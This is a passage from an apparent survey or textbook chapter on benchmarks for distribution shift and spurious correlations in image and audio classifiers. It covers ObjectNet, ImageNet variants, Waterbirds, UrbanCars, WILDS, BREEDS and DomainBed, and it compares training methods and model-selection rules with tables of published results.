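Sorting existing pictures limits researchers to whatever people happened to photograph. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead had crowdworkers photograph household objects in their own homes. The researchers randomly assigned each picture one of four rooms, three camera angles and 50 object rotations. An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to hold or place the object. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 pictures. Many of those they discarded showed a screen instead of a real object.

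Random assignment breaks the usual link between objects and places. A teapot is as likely to be in a bedroom as in a kitchen, so the room doesn't help predict the label, as in the 50% row of the cow example. Some other links remain, because workers hold certain objects more often than others and some kinds of object tend to have a particular colour.

ObjectNet shares 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet. Six ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet's pictures of these classes than on ImageNet's own pictures. Training on eight ObjectNet pictures per class, which the dataset's licence otherwise forbids, raised ResNet-152's accuracy only from 29% to 39%. The same number of pictures per class raised accuracy by an average of about 37 points on 11 other datasets. Barbu and colleagues take this as evidence that the randomised conditions cause the difficulty,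 rather than a general difference in how the two datasets look.

ResNet-152's accuracy was 15 points higher in the best room than in the worst, and the gap was 20 points for rotations and 15 for camera angles. These gaps are probably too high because the researchers ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging, and each class has only about 160 pictures, or about 40 per room. At an accuracy near 30%, chance alone would typically put the best of four rooms more than ten points above the worst.

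Clutter also explains part of the drop. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) drew boxes around the labelled objects and ran six classifiers on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the full pictures with the same code, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Borji's full-picture scores were lower than the original ones, so the improvement over the published results was only around 10 points. As with ImageNet-A, the gain from cropping does not cleanly measure how much the classifiers rely on the background. A large gap remained after cropping, and Borji agrees that ObjectNet is a hard test of generalization.

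### Which methods helped on which shifts

Hendrycks and colleagues summarised their experiments in a table, where a plus sign means that a method helped and a minus sign means either that there was evidence it didn't help or that there was no evidence it did. The table includes Real Blurry Images, their fourth new dataset, which consists of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They found the photographs on Flickr by searching for the name of each class with the word "blurry" added.

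| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | + | − | not tested |
| Self-attention | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |
| Diverse data augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pretraining on more data | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |

Self-attention here means added layers that let a network relate distant parts of an image. No method has a plus in every column, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a single quantity that one benchmark could measure. It recommends testing on several distribution shifts, and testing ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

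The plus and minus signs are rough summaries. On DeepFashion Remixed, pretraining on ImageNet-21K gets a minus because it raised the average OOD score from 55.1 to 58.3 but raised the ID score by the same 3.2 points, leaving the gap between them unchanged. On Real Blurry Images, it gets a plus for lowering the error from 58.7% to 54.8%, although there is no matching set of sharp photographs to measure such a gap. On ImageNet-R, the minus for pretraining applies only to ImageNet-21K. Networks pretrained on Instagram pictures did far better, though they had probably seen many renditions.

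DeepAugment with AugMix was the best of the ResNet-50 methods on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, but DeepAugment worsened performance on the French storefronts. A researcher who tested only on the first two datasets would have missed this.

### Do artificial corruptions stand in for natural changes?

Researchers can corrupt existing photographs with software almost effortlessly, but collecting 50,000 new ones takes thousands of people. If robustness to corruptions carried over to natural shifts, they could do most of their testing on corrupted images. Taori and colleagues first circulated evidence in late 2019 that it mostly does not carry over, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* was partly a reply.

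Taori and colleagues studied 204 ImageNet models. Among the models that used a robustness method or extra training data, they tested whether resistance to corruptions correlated with effective robustness on natural test sets. Effective robustness is accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts. One of the test sets was ImageNetV2, which a team including some of the same researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and two others contained video frames. The correlation would be 1 if resistance to corruptions predicted effective robustness perfectly, and 0 if it didn't predict it at all.

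| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 0.52 |

Even where a correlation existed, training on the corruption did not necessarily help. A network trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point when the test pictures were altered in the same way, while an ordinary network lost 12. But on a test of neighbouring video frames, it lost 18 points, almost as many as the ordinary network's 19.

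Hendrycks and colleagues answered with two counterexamples. DeepAugment and AugMix distort images artificially, yet they reduced errors on real paintings and toys. The methods that helped with ImageNet-C's artificial blur also helped with Real Blurry Images. The researchers called the results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks.

Methods rank in nearly the same order on artificial and real blur, but their improvements are smaller on real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues report that DeepAugment with AugMix cut ResNet-50's error from 65% to 45% on artificial blur and from 58.7% to 51.7% on real blur, about a third as much. AugMix alone reduced error by 11 points on artificial blur and the larger ResNet-152 reduced it by 7, but both reduced it by a little over 4 points on real blur. Gains on artificial blur therefore carried over less to real blur when they came from training on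 artificial distortions. With only 1,000 photographs of real blur, differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to rank the methods.

Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own comparison. Across all models with a robustness method or extra data, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to renditions was 0.35. Among models with a robustness method other than adversarial training, it was 0.76. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 10.2 points higher on ImageNet-R than would be expected from its ordinary accuracy. DeepAugment brought no such benefit on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

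Hendrycks and colleagues showed that robustness to artificial changes can carry over to natural ones. Taori and colleagues showed that a good corruption score does not guarantee robustness to an arbitrary natural shift. These findings are compatible, because whether robustness carries over seems to depend on what the natural shift changes. Renditions and real blur alter texture and fine detail, as most corruptions do. ObjectNet changes the object's pose and surroundings, and training with added noise does not prepare a network for changes such as a chair turned upside down.

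The correlation of 0.24 on ImageNetV2 is weak evidence against corruption benchmarks, because corruption scores had very little left to predict there. Ordinary accuracy already predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and the largest effective robustness among the more accurate models was 2.1 points. ObjectNet is a better test because models lose so much accuracy on it, and it showed no correlation. Some of the models had also trained on ImageNet-C's own corruptions, against its rules, which could have weakened the correlations by inflating their corruption scores.

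Later results follow the same pattern. One training method in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) improved a network's mCE from 82.4 to 79.6 and its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 18.0% to 23.2%, but the network's accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell from 63.0% to 60.8%, about as much as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural distribution shifts much better than others, which suggests that a plain average over 15 corruptions is not the best choice.

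The comparison closest to practical use comes from driving. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models had all trained on the same set of street photographs. The researchers compared the models' average scores on artificially corrupted versions of similar photographs with their average scores on real pictures taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. The correlation was 0.76, and the paper concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones.

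Taori and colleagues' objection applies to these raw scores. A better model will tend to do better on both tests whether or not it is more robust, so part of the 0.76 reflects general quality. This matters more for studying robustness than for picking the best model for bad weather. For either purpose, single corruptions can be poor proxies for the conditions they imitate. Artificial snow tracked real snow well, at 0.87, but artificial fog tracked real fog at only 0.35, and changes in brightness tracked night-time scenes at 0.27. The frost corruption, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the scene, predicted performance in real fog about twice as well as the fog corruption did.

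## Breaking a known correlation

To test whether a model relies on a particular spurious feature, researchers train it on data in which that feature usually agrees with the label, then test it on data in which the two disagree. They can work out in advance what a model would score if it used only that feature, and compare this with its actual score. This is a more direct test than blurring images, which may or may not disturb the cue the model relies on.

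### Digits in two colours

Colored MNIST, the simplest of these tests, comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The researchers flip a random quarter of the labels, so even a model that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time. They then assign red to one label and green to the other, but give the wrong colour to 10% of the digits in one training group, 20% in the other and 90% in the test set.

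| Rule or training method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Digit only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |

The flipped labels make colour a better predictor than digit shape in training, so ERM favours it. The test accuracy of 17.1% is strong evidence that the network learned to rely on colour, because a network that ignored colour and couldn't read the digits would score about 50%. Low scores on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, however, could result from difficulty alone.

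The paper proposes invariant risk minimization, a method for finding features whose relation to the label is the same in both training groups. This is true of the digit but not the colour. The method lowers training accuracy but gives a much better test score.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a more realistic version called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or forest. The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, compared with 50% in the test set.

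They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Its training set has 71,629 dark-haired women, 66,874 dark-haired men and 22,880 blond women, but only 1,387 blond men.

Each combination of label and spurious feature is a group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g / images in g).

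On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The table shows how both can be true. Its group sizes are those of the training set, which Sagawa and colleagues use to weight the average. Its accuracies are invented to match the two published figures.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
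| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99% | 72.2 points |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 90% | 3.5 points |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 95% | 20.9 points |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 60% | 0.7 points |
| Average | 4,795 | 97.3% | |

This model's average accuracy would still be 96.6% if it got every waterbird on land wrong. Sagawa and colleagues saw a similar result when they stopped ordinary training after one pass through the data. Worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, but average accuracy was 93.8%, only 3.5 points lower than after full training. On CelebA, full training gave an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

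Class imbalance probably contributes to the low score, along with the background. Waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training images, so guessing "landbird" for an ambiguous image is more likely to be correct. Comparing the two groups of waterbirds removes most of this effect, because they share a label and differ only in background. Their scores in the table differ by 35 points.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a network to reduce its loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. With early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. The method requires a group label for every training image. For Waterbirds, the researchers also chose their settings using a validation set with balanced backgrounds, which they note a developer would not usually have.

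Worst-group accuracy is an average over the worst group, so it can hide failures within that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority groups of Waterbirds. Most of the methods it compared then had lower worst-group accuracy, even though the set of groups stayed the same.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

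Whereas Waterbirds puts an object in conflict with its background, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put an object's shape in conflict with its texture. They used style transfer to give one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures, across 16 categories. All four networks in the study had classified the original pictures and textures correctly, so a network that ignored the cat's shape in a cue-conflict image had been able to recognise the cat in the original picture.

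An image of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, so the test measures shape bias instead of accuracy. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a network names the shape in 20 images, the texture in 60 and something else in 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%.

People chose the shape in 95.9% of such answers. ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. One likely reason is that texture is usually enough to classify ImageNet images. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random artworks, its shape bias rose to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture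 comes largely from the training data.

The exact percentages are less reliable. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise, and the score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) argues that the images contain more texture than shape, because style transfer covers the background as well as the object. When the background was blanked out and then gradually restored, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. A different way of making the images would have given a figure other than 22.1%. But people shown the same images still chose the shape, so the contrast between people and networks holds.

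### Swapped and generated backgrounds

Pasting an object onto a new background leaves unnatural edges, which could lower accuracy even for a model that ignores backgrounds. ImageNet-9, built by Kai Xiao and colleagues from nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, controls for this with two test sets of pasted images. Mixed-Same gives each object the background of another picture from its own class, while Mixed-Rand uses the background of a picture from a randomly chosen class. Accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand estimates how much the model gains from a background that matches the object's class.

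*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) measured this difference for many models. It was 5.2 points for a standard ResNet-50 and ranged from 2.9 to 10.4 points for models pretrained on billions of Instagram images. These effects are modest compared with those on Waterbirds, whose creators planted the correlation in the training data.

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spawrious* that Colored MNIST is too simple to resemble real backgrounds, and that balancing the classes removes most of the difficulty of Waterbirds and CelebA. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, with equal numbers of each breed. They then discarded pictures in which a captioning model detected no dog.

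In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training group and 87% in the other, and the rest have a background that all the breeds share. At test time, each breed appears on a background that belonged to another breed in training. In the many-to-many version, each pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds, and the two pairs of breeds trade backgrounds for the test. In the hardest split, the training pictures show bulldogs and dachshunds on beaches and in snow, and Labradors and corgis in mountains and deserts. A model can identify the pair from the background, but it needs the dog's appearance to tell the two breeds apart.

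All the methods scored 98% to 99% on in-distribution pictures. On the hardest split, ResNet-50 scored 58.7% with ordinary training, and the best of the five other methods reached 68.9%. Guessing would give 25%, but a model that relied only on the background would score zero, because the background always points to the wrong pair of breeds. The networks evidently used both the dog and the background. Consistent with this, the most common error in the hardest one-to-one split was to label a dachshund on snow as a Labrador, the breed that mostly appeared on snow in training.

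Lynch and colleagues chose the difficulty levels by how badly models with ordinary training performed, and they give no theoretical reason why some splits are harder than others. "Hard" therefore means hard for one kind of model, as it does for ImageNet-A.

CounterAnimal, which Qizhou Wang and colleagues released in 2024, sorts real photographs of animals by background, for example separating polar bears on snow from those on grass. It avoids artificial edges because it doesn't use pasted or generated images, but the two sets of photographs can also differ in pose, lighting and distance.

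### Background noise

Sound suits this design well because adding two recordings together is roughly what happens when two things make a noise at once. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixed a foreground sound, such as a cough, with an unrelated background, such as church bells, played 8 decibels quieter. Annotators kept 16,378 of the 50,116 mixtures, discarding those in which the background was inaudible, drowned out the foreground or contained other sounds.

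The task is few-shot classification, in which a model gets one or five labelled clips of each of several new sounds and has to classify further clips. In the ID test, each sound keeps the backgrounds it had in the labelled clips. In the OOD test, the backgrounds change, and some overlap with those of other classes. A harder version increases the overlap until every background in one class's labelled clips also appears in the test clips of every other class. Abu Ayoub and colleagues report that all the methods lost more accuracy in this version than in the standard OOD test. Making the background louder also widened the gap between ID and OOD accuracy.

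They also tested clips with no background. Accuracy on these clips was between the ID and OOD results, so familiar backgrounds helped the models and misleading ones hurt them.

Large pretrained audio models did not remove the problem. With CLAP, one such model, and five labelled clips per sound, the score of a standard method that assigns each clip to the nearest class average fell from 95.3% to 87.0%. Proto-LP's score fell only from 97.4% to 95.7% with the same model, but it needs a batch of test clips because it classifies them together, using similarities among them.

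Abu Ayoub and colleagues propose that backgrounds mostly change the length, rather than the direction, of the vector (list of numbers) that a model produces for each clip. If so, methods that ignore length should be robust to backgrounds. Their results only partly fit this explanation. Baseline++, which compares only directions, lost 8.7 points with CLAP, slightly more than the 8.3 points lost by the nearest-average method.

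### Shortcuts that are not on the list

A benchmark of this kind tests only the cues its builders thought of. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, a good score shows that a model avoids a particular shortcut but doesn't show that it uses relevant features. The model may have switched to another shortcut.

Li and colleagues found a previously unlisted shortcut in ImageNet after the dataset had been heavily used for a decade. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, apparently from the companies that make the cartons, but none of the carton pictures in the standard test set has one. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test picture, ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The carton shortcut probably explains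 only part of that fall, because the average probability that ResNet-50 assigned to "carton" rose by less than eight points and the watermark also covers the middle of each picture.

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to find out what happens when a model can use several shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each agree with the label in 95% of the training images. Both disagree with it in 0.25% of them. The accuracies below are calculated from the gaps that the paper reports.

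| Training method | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| CutMix | 51.6% | 91.8% | 10.1% |

When group DRO had labels only for the background, the network handled misleading backgrounds better and misleading objects much worse. Labels for only the object had the reverse effect. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They found the same pattern with three other methods that use shortcut labels. Their own method, which trains a separate final layer for each known type of shortcut, did well on all three gaps, but someone has to identify the types beforehand.

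The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Training on repainted pictures reduced ResNet-50's accuracy drop on them from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the watermark's effect on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points and the ImageNet-9 difference grew from 5.2 to 5.7. The test set has only 50 carton pictures, so the six-point increase corresponds to three pictures.

The last column of the table does not fit the metaphor neatly. With labels for one shortcut, group DRO did worse on one group but better on the group where both cues mislead, though that group remained the worst. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains why this can happen, using a simplified model in which every cue casts a weighted vote and the classifier is right when the votes for the correct label outweigh the others.

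Suppose the classifier gives the car's shape a weight of 2, the background 4 and the object 3, and is right when the total is positive. If only the object is misleading, the classifier is right, because 2 + 4 − 3 = 3. If the background is misleading too, it is wrong, because 2 − 4 − 3 = −5. Removing the background's influence makes the classifier wrong when only the object is misleading (2 − 3 = −1), because the background had outweighed the object. When both are misleading, the total rises from −5 to −1, but the classifier is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, removing the influence of another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups.

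Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut, training models on images edited to break one or both correlations.

| Correlation broken in training | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | not listed here | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not listed here | 85.8% |

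Breaking both correlations raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The result depends on clean edits, since worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the background edits also replaced the bird with one from the other class.

The theorem doesn't cover every method that weakens a shortcut. The patch-pasting method CutMix reduced reliance on the object in UrbanCars, but accuracy fell from 28.4% to 10.1% where both cues mislead. Removing some shortcuts also doesn't protect a model from the rest. In an experiment with eight planted shortcuts, Alavi removed four, and accuracy fell by 42 points on groups where only the other four misled the model. Alavi recommends reporting results for every group, which would show both the improvement in the worst case and the resulting losses elsewhere.

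### Which benchmark to believe

Developers use these benchmarks to choose among training methods, but Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the benchmarks often disagree. In published results, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods. Accuracies on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts, were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

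Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark. A model trained in the ordinary way should do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is nothing to fix. Different methods should get different scores. And the benchmark's results should agree with those of benchmarks that pose a similar problem and differ from those of benchmarks that don't.

The third criterion requires a measure of similarity. They train one model normally and another with extra weight on rare groups, then compare how well each predicts the labels in the worst test group:

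K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model)].

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot, so the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty, while a K near zero means that the correlation hardly matters. They then checked whether each benchmark agreed less with the others as the difference in K grew.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
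|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points, and a higher number in the last column is better. ImageNet-9 fails all three criteria, but Bell and colleagues scored it by worst-group accuracy, so their verdict applies to its use for ranking methods, not to the difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. CelebA does well on the criteria, but Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use it as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels, assigned by outside annotators, reinforce views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

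They advise developers with a new dataset to drop the invalid benchmarks, calculate K for the new data and pick the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one. Matching on K gave the best result or tied for best on five of them.

The gains were small. Matching on K raised worst-group accuracy by a mean of about 0.3 points across the eight datasets, compared with choosing the method that had the best average over all benchmarks. Averaging over only the valid benchmarks raised it by about 0.8 points over the same baseline. Dropping bad benchmarks therefore has somewhat better support than matching on K, though eight datasets are too few to settle the question.

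K may be more useful for deciding whether a shortcut is the problem. One of the eight datasets, Dollar Street, contains photographs of household objects from around the world, and image classifiers are known to do worse on such photographs from non-Western regions. K was low for Dollar Street, which suggests that most of the difficulty there has a cause other than the spurious correlations a developer might otherwise try to remove.

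## Holding out whole hospitals, cameras and styles

Researchers can also test for shortcuts without naming a cue in advance, by holding out a whole domain. They train a model on data from several hospitals, cameras or drawing styles, then test it on one that supplied no training data. A cue that works only in the training domains should fail there. Researchers call this task domain generalization.

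When a benchmark holds out a whole hospital, a low score is harder to explain. The new hospital has different equipment and patients, so a model may lose accuracy because it relied on a shortcut, because the images look unfamiliar, or because the cases are harder.

### Ten camera locations for training, nine for testing

Beery and colleagues collected wildlife pictures from fixed cameras at 20 randomly chosen locations in the American Southwest, a dataset now usually called Terra Incognita. They used ten locations for training, one for validation and nine for the OOD test. At the ten training locations, they trained the classifier on pictures from even-numbered days and used pictures from odd-numbered days for the ID test. Alternating the days kept seasonal changes in vegetation from adding a second distribution shift.

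On whole pictures, the error rate was 22 points higher at new locations than at familiar ones. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on crops around the animals, the gap halved to about 11 points, with error rates of 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. As with ImageNet-A, removing the background may not explain all of that reduction. The remaining gap could come from lighting, camera angle or the camera itself, since some cameras use infrared and others a white flash.

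A model can use the background as a shortcut here because each location has its own mix of species, so a familiar hillside helps predict which animal is in the picture. Using all the training pictures from each location instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Detecting animals generalized better to new locations than identifying their species. A detector's mean average precision fell from about 77% at familiar locations to about 71% at new ones.

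### Three hospitals for training, a fifth for testing

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) applied the same design to cancer diagnosis. Its Camelyon17 dataset uses 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to predict whether the centre of a small patch cut from a slide contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supplied the 302,436 training patches. The researchers used patches from a fourth hospital to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They tested on the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive.

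Ten training runs of the same network, each with a different random seed, averaged 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also varied widely between runs at the fifth hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set to check whether that hospital's patches were simply harder to classify. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The shift therefore caused at least about 12 points of the drop in accuracy, and probably more, since one slide is a small sample of the hospital's data.

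The likely cause is variation between hospitals in the colour of the stain that makes tissue visible under a microscope. Earlier researchers had closed the gap on a related dataset from the same slides by varying the stain colours during training. The network may have learned colour differences between tumour and normal tissue that hold under the training hospitals' stains but not under the fifth's. It probably did not learn to associate particular hospitals with tumours, because each hospital contributed equal numbers of tumour and normal patches.

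### Ten datasets from practice

Camelyon17 is one of ten datasets in WILDS. The table gives the ID score, the OOD score with ordinary training (ERM), and the best OOD score among three methods designed for distribution shift. These methods are invariant risk minimization (IRM), group DRO, and CORAL, which penalizes differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features. The metrics differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

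| Task | What changes | ID | OOD, ERM | OOD, best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species | camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Tumour tissue | hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | experimental batch | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| Properties of molecules | molecular structure | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Wheat heads in fields | country | 63.3 | 49.6 | 47.9 (ERM 51.2 on the same test) |
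| Toxic comments | worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Land use from satellites | year, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Wealth from satellites | country | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Product ratings | reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Code completion | code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

The specialized methods helped substantially only on the toxic-comment task, which holds out no domain. The groups that matter at test time already appear in the training data, some in small numbers, so a method can give them more weight.

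Koh and colleagues included shifts in WILDS only if they caused a large drop in performance. They left out several changes of product category, reviewer and year in Amazon and Yelp reviews because the drops were modest. WILDS is therefore useful for developing remedies, but it can't be used to estimate how often a change of setting hurts performance.

They also chose the comparison for the OOD score carefully. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where they grow densely, so a model may do worse in a new country with denser wheat even if the shift itself does not reduce its accuracy. Where they had enough data, they compared the model with one trained partly on the test domains, as they did with the extra slide. They used this check to rule out one candidate dataset, on police searches for weapons in New York. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training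 on the groups with the worst results did not narrow the differences, so the shift had not caused them.

### Holding out breeds

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) creates unseen domains without collecting or altering any pictures. It groups ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as "dog", then randomly assigns the original classes within each group to training or testing. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise a Dalmatian. The training and testing pictures both come from ImageNet, so differences in how people collected them can't explain a drop in accuracy.

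ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a hierarchy that groups words by meaning, so umbrellas and roofs both fall under "coverings". Santurkar and colleagues manually reorganized the hierarchy by appearance and built four tasks from it, each with 13 to 30 broad classes.

In most cases, accuracy fell by more than 30% on the unseen subclasses. To see whether the tasks were fair, the researchers showed people two unnamed groups of training pictures and asked them to sort new pictures into one or the other. People did almost as well on unseen subclasses as on familiar ones. On the same two-way task, the best network did better than people on familiar subclasses but worse on unseen ones.

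These drops need not involve a spurious feature, since a network may have learned real features that only some dogs have, such as curly or wiry coats. Retraining only the network's last layer on the unseen subclasses recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the network had already learned many of the features it needed. After this retraining, networks originally trained on repainted pictures did consistently worse than the others. Repainting discourages reliance on texture and had helped with ImageNet-R's paintings and toys, but Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be useful for their tasks.

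### Choosing a model without seeing the answers

Researchers usually train many models with different settings, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty, and keep the one that scores best on validation data. Validation data normally come from the same source as the test data, but in domain generalization they can't, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that earlier papers had handled this inconsistently, and that some did not report how they chose their settings. They built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST use handwritten digits. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet contain different styles of picture, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and the last dataset is a version of Terra Incognita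 with four camera locations. The researchers held out each domain in turn and compared three rules for choosing among 20 random settings:

- **Training-domain validation** keeps the candidate that does best on unused examples from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains with each setting several times, leaving out a different training domain each time. It keeps the setting with the best average on the omitted domains, then retrains on all of them.
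- **Test-domain validation** keeps the candidate that does best on a sample from the test domain.

Colored MNIST shows how the third rule, test-domain validation, reveals information about the test group. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in the training groups, so training-domain validation favours a network that uses colour. With training-domain validation, IRM scored 10.1% on the test group, where the link between colour and label is reversed. With test-domain validation, it scored 65.2%. That is close to the 66.9% in the paper that introduced IRM, but choosing those settings required labelled examples from the reversed group. ERM also improved, from 10.0% to 30.0%.

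The leak can occur without a reversed cue. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs that differed only in their random seed. If these scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs would average about 12 points more than a typical run, or roughly 82% instead of 70%. The chosen network would really be that accurate at the fifth hospital, but there would be no reason to expect the same accuracy at a sixth.

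Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited how far methods could be tuned to the test domain by allowing only 20 evaluations on it and scoring each network only at the end of training. They still don't consider test-domain validation a valid way to benchmark. They also argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

### Ordinary training against the specialists

DomainBed compared ERM with eight specialized methods under identical conditions, which required training 45,900 networks. The table gives OOD accuracy averaged over all seven datasets.

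| Rule for choosing settings | ERM | Best specialized method | Worst specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

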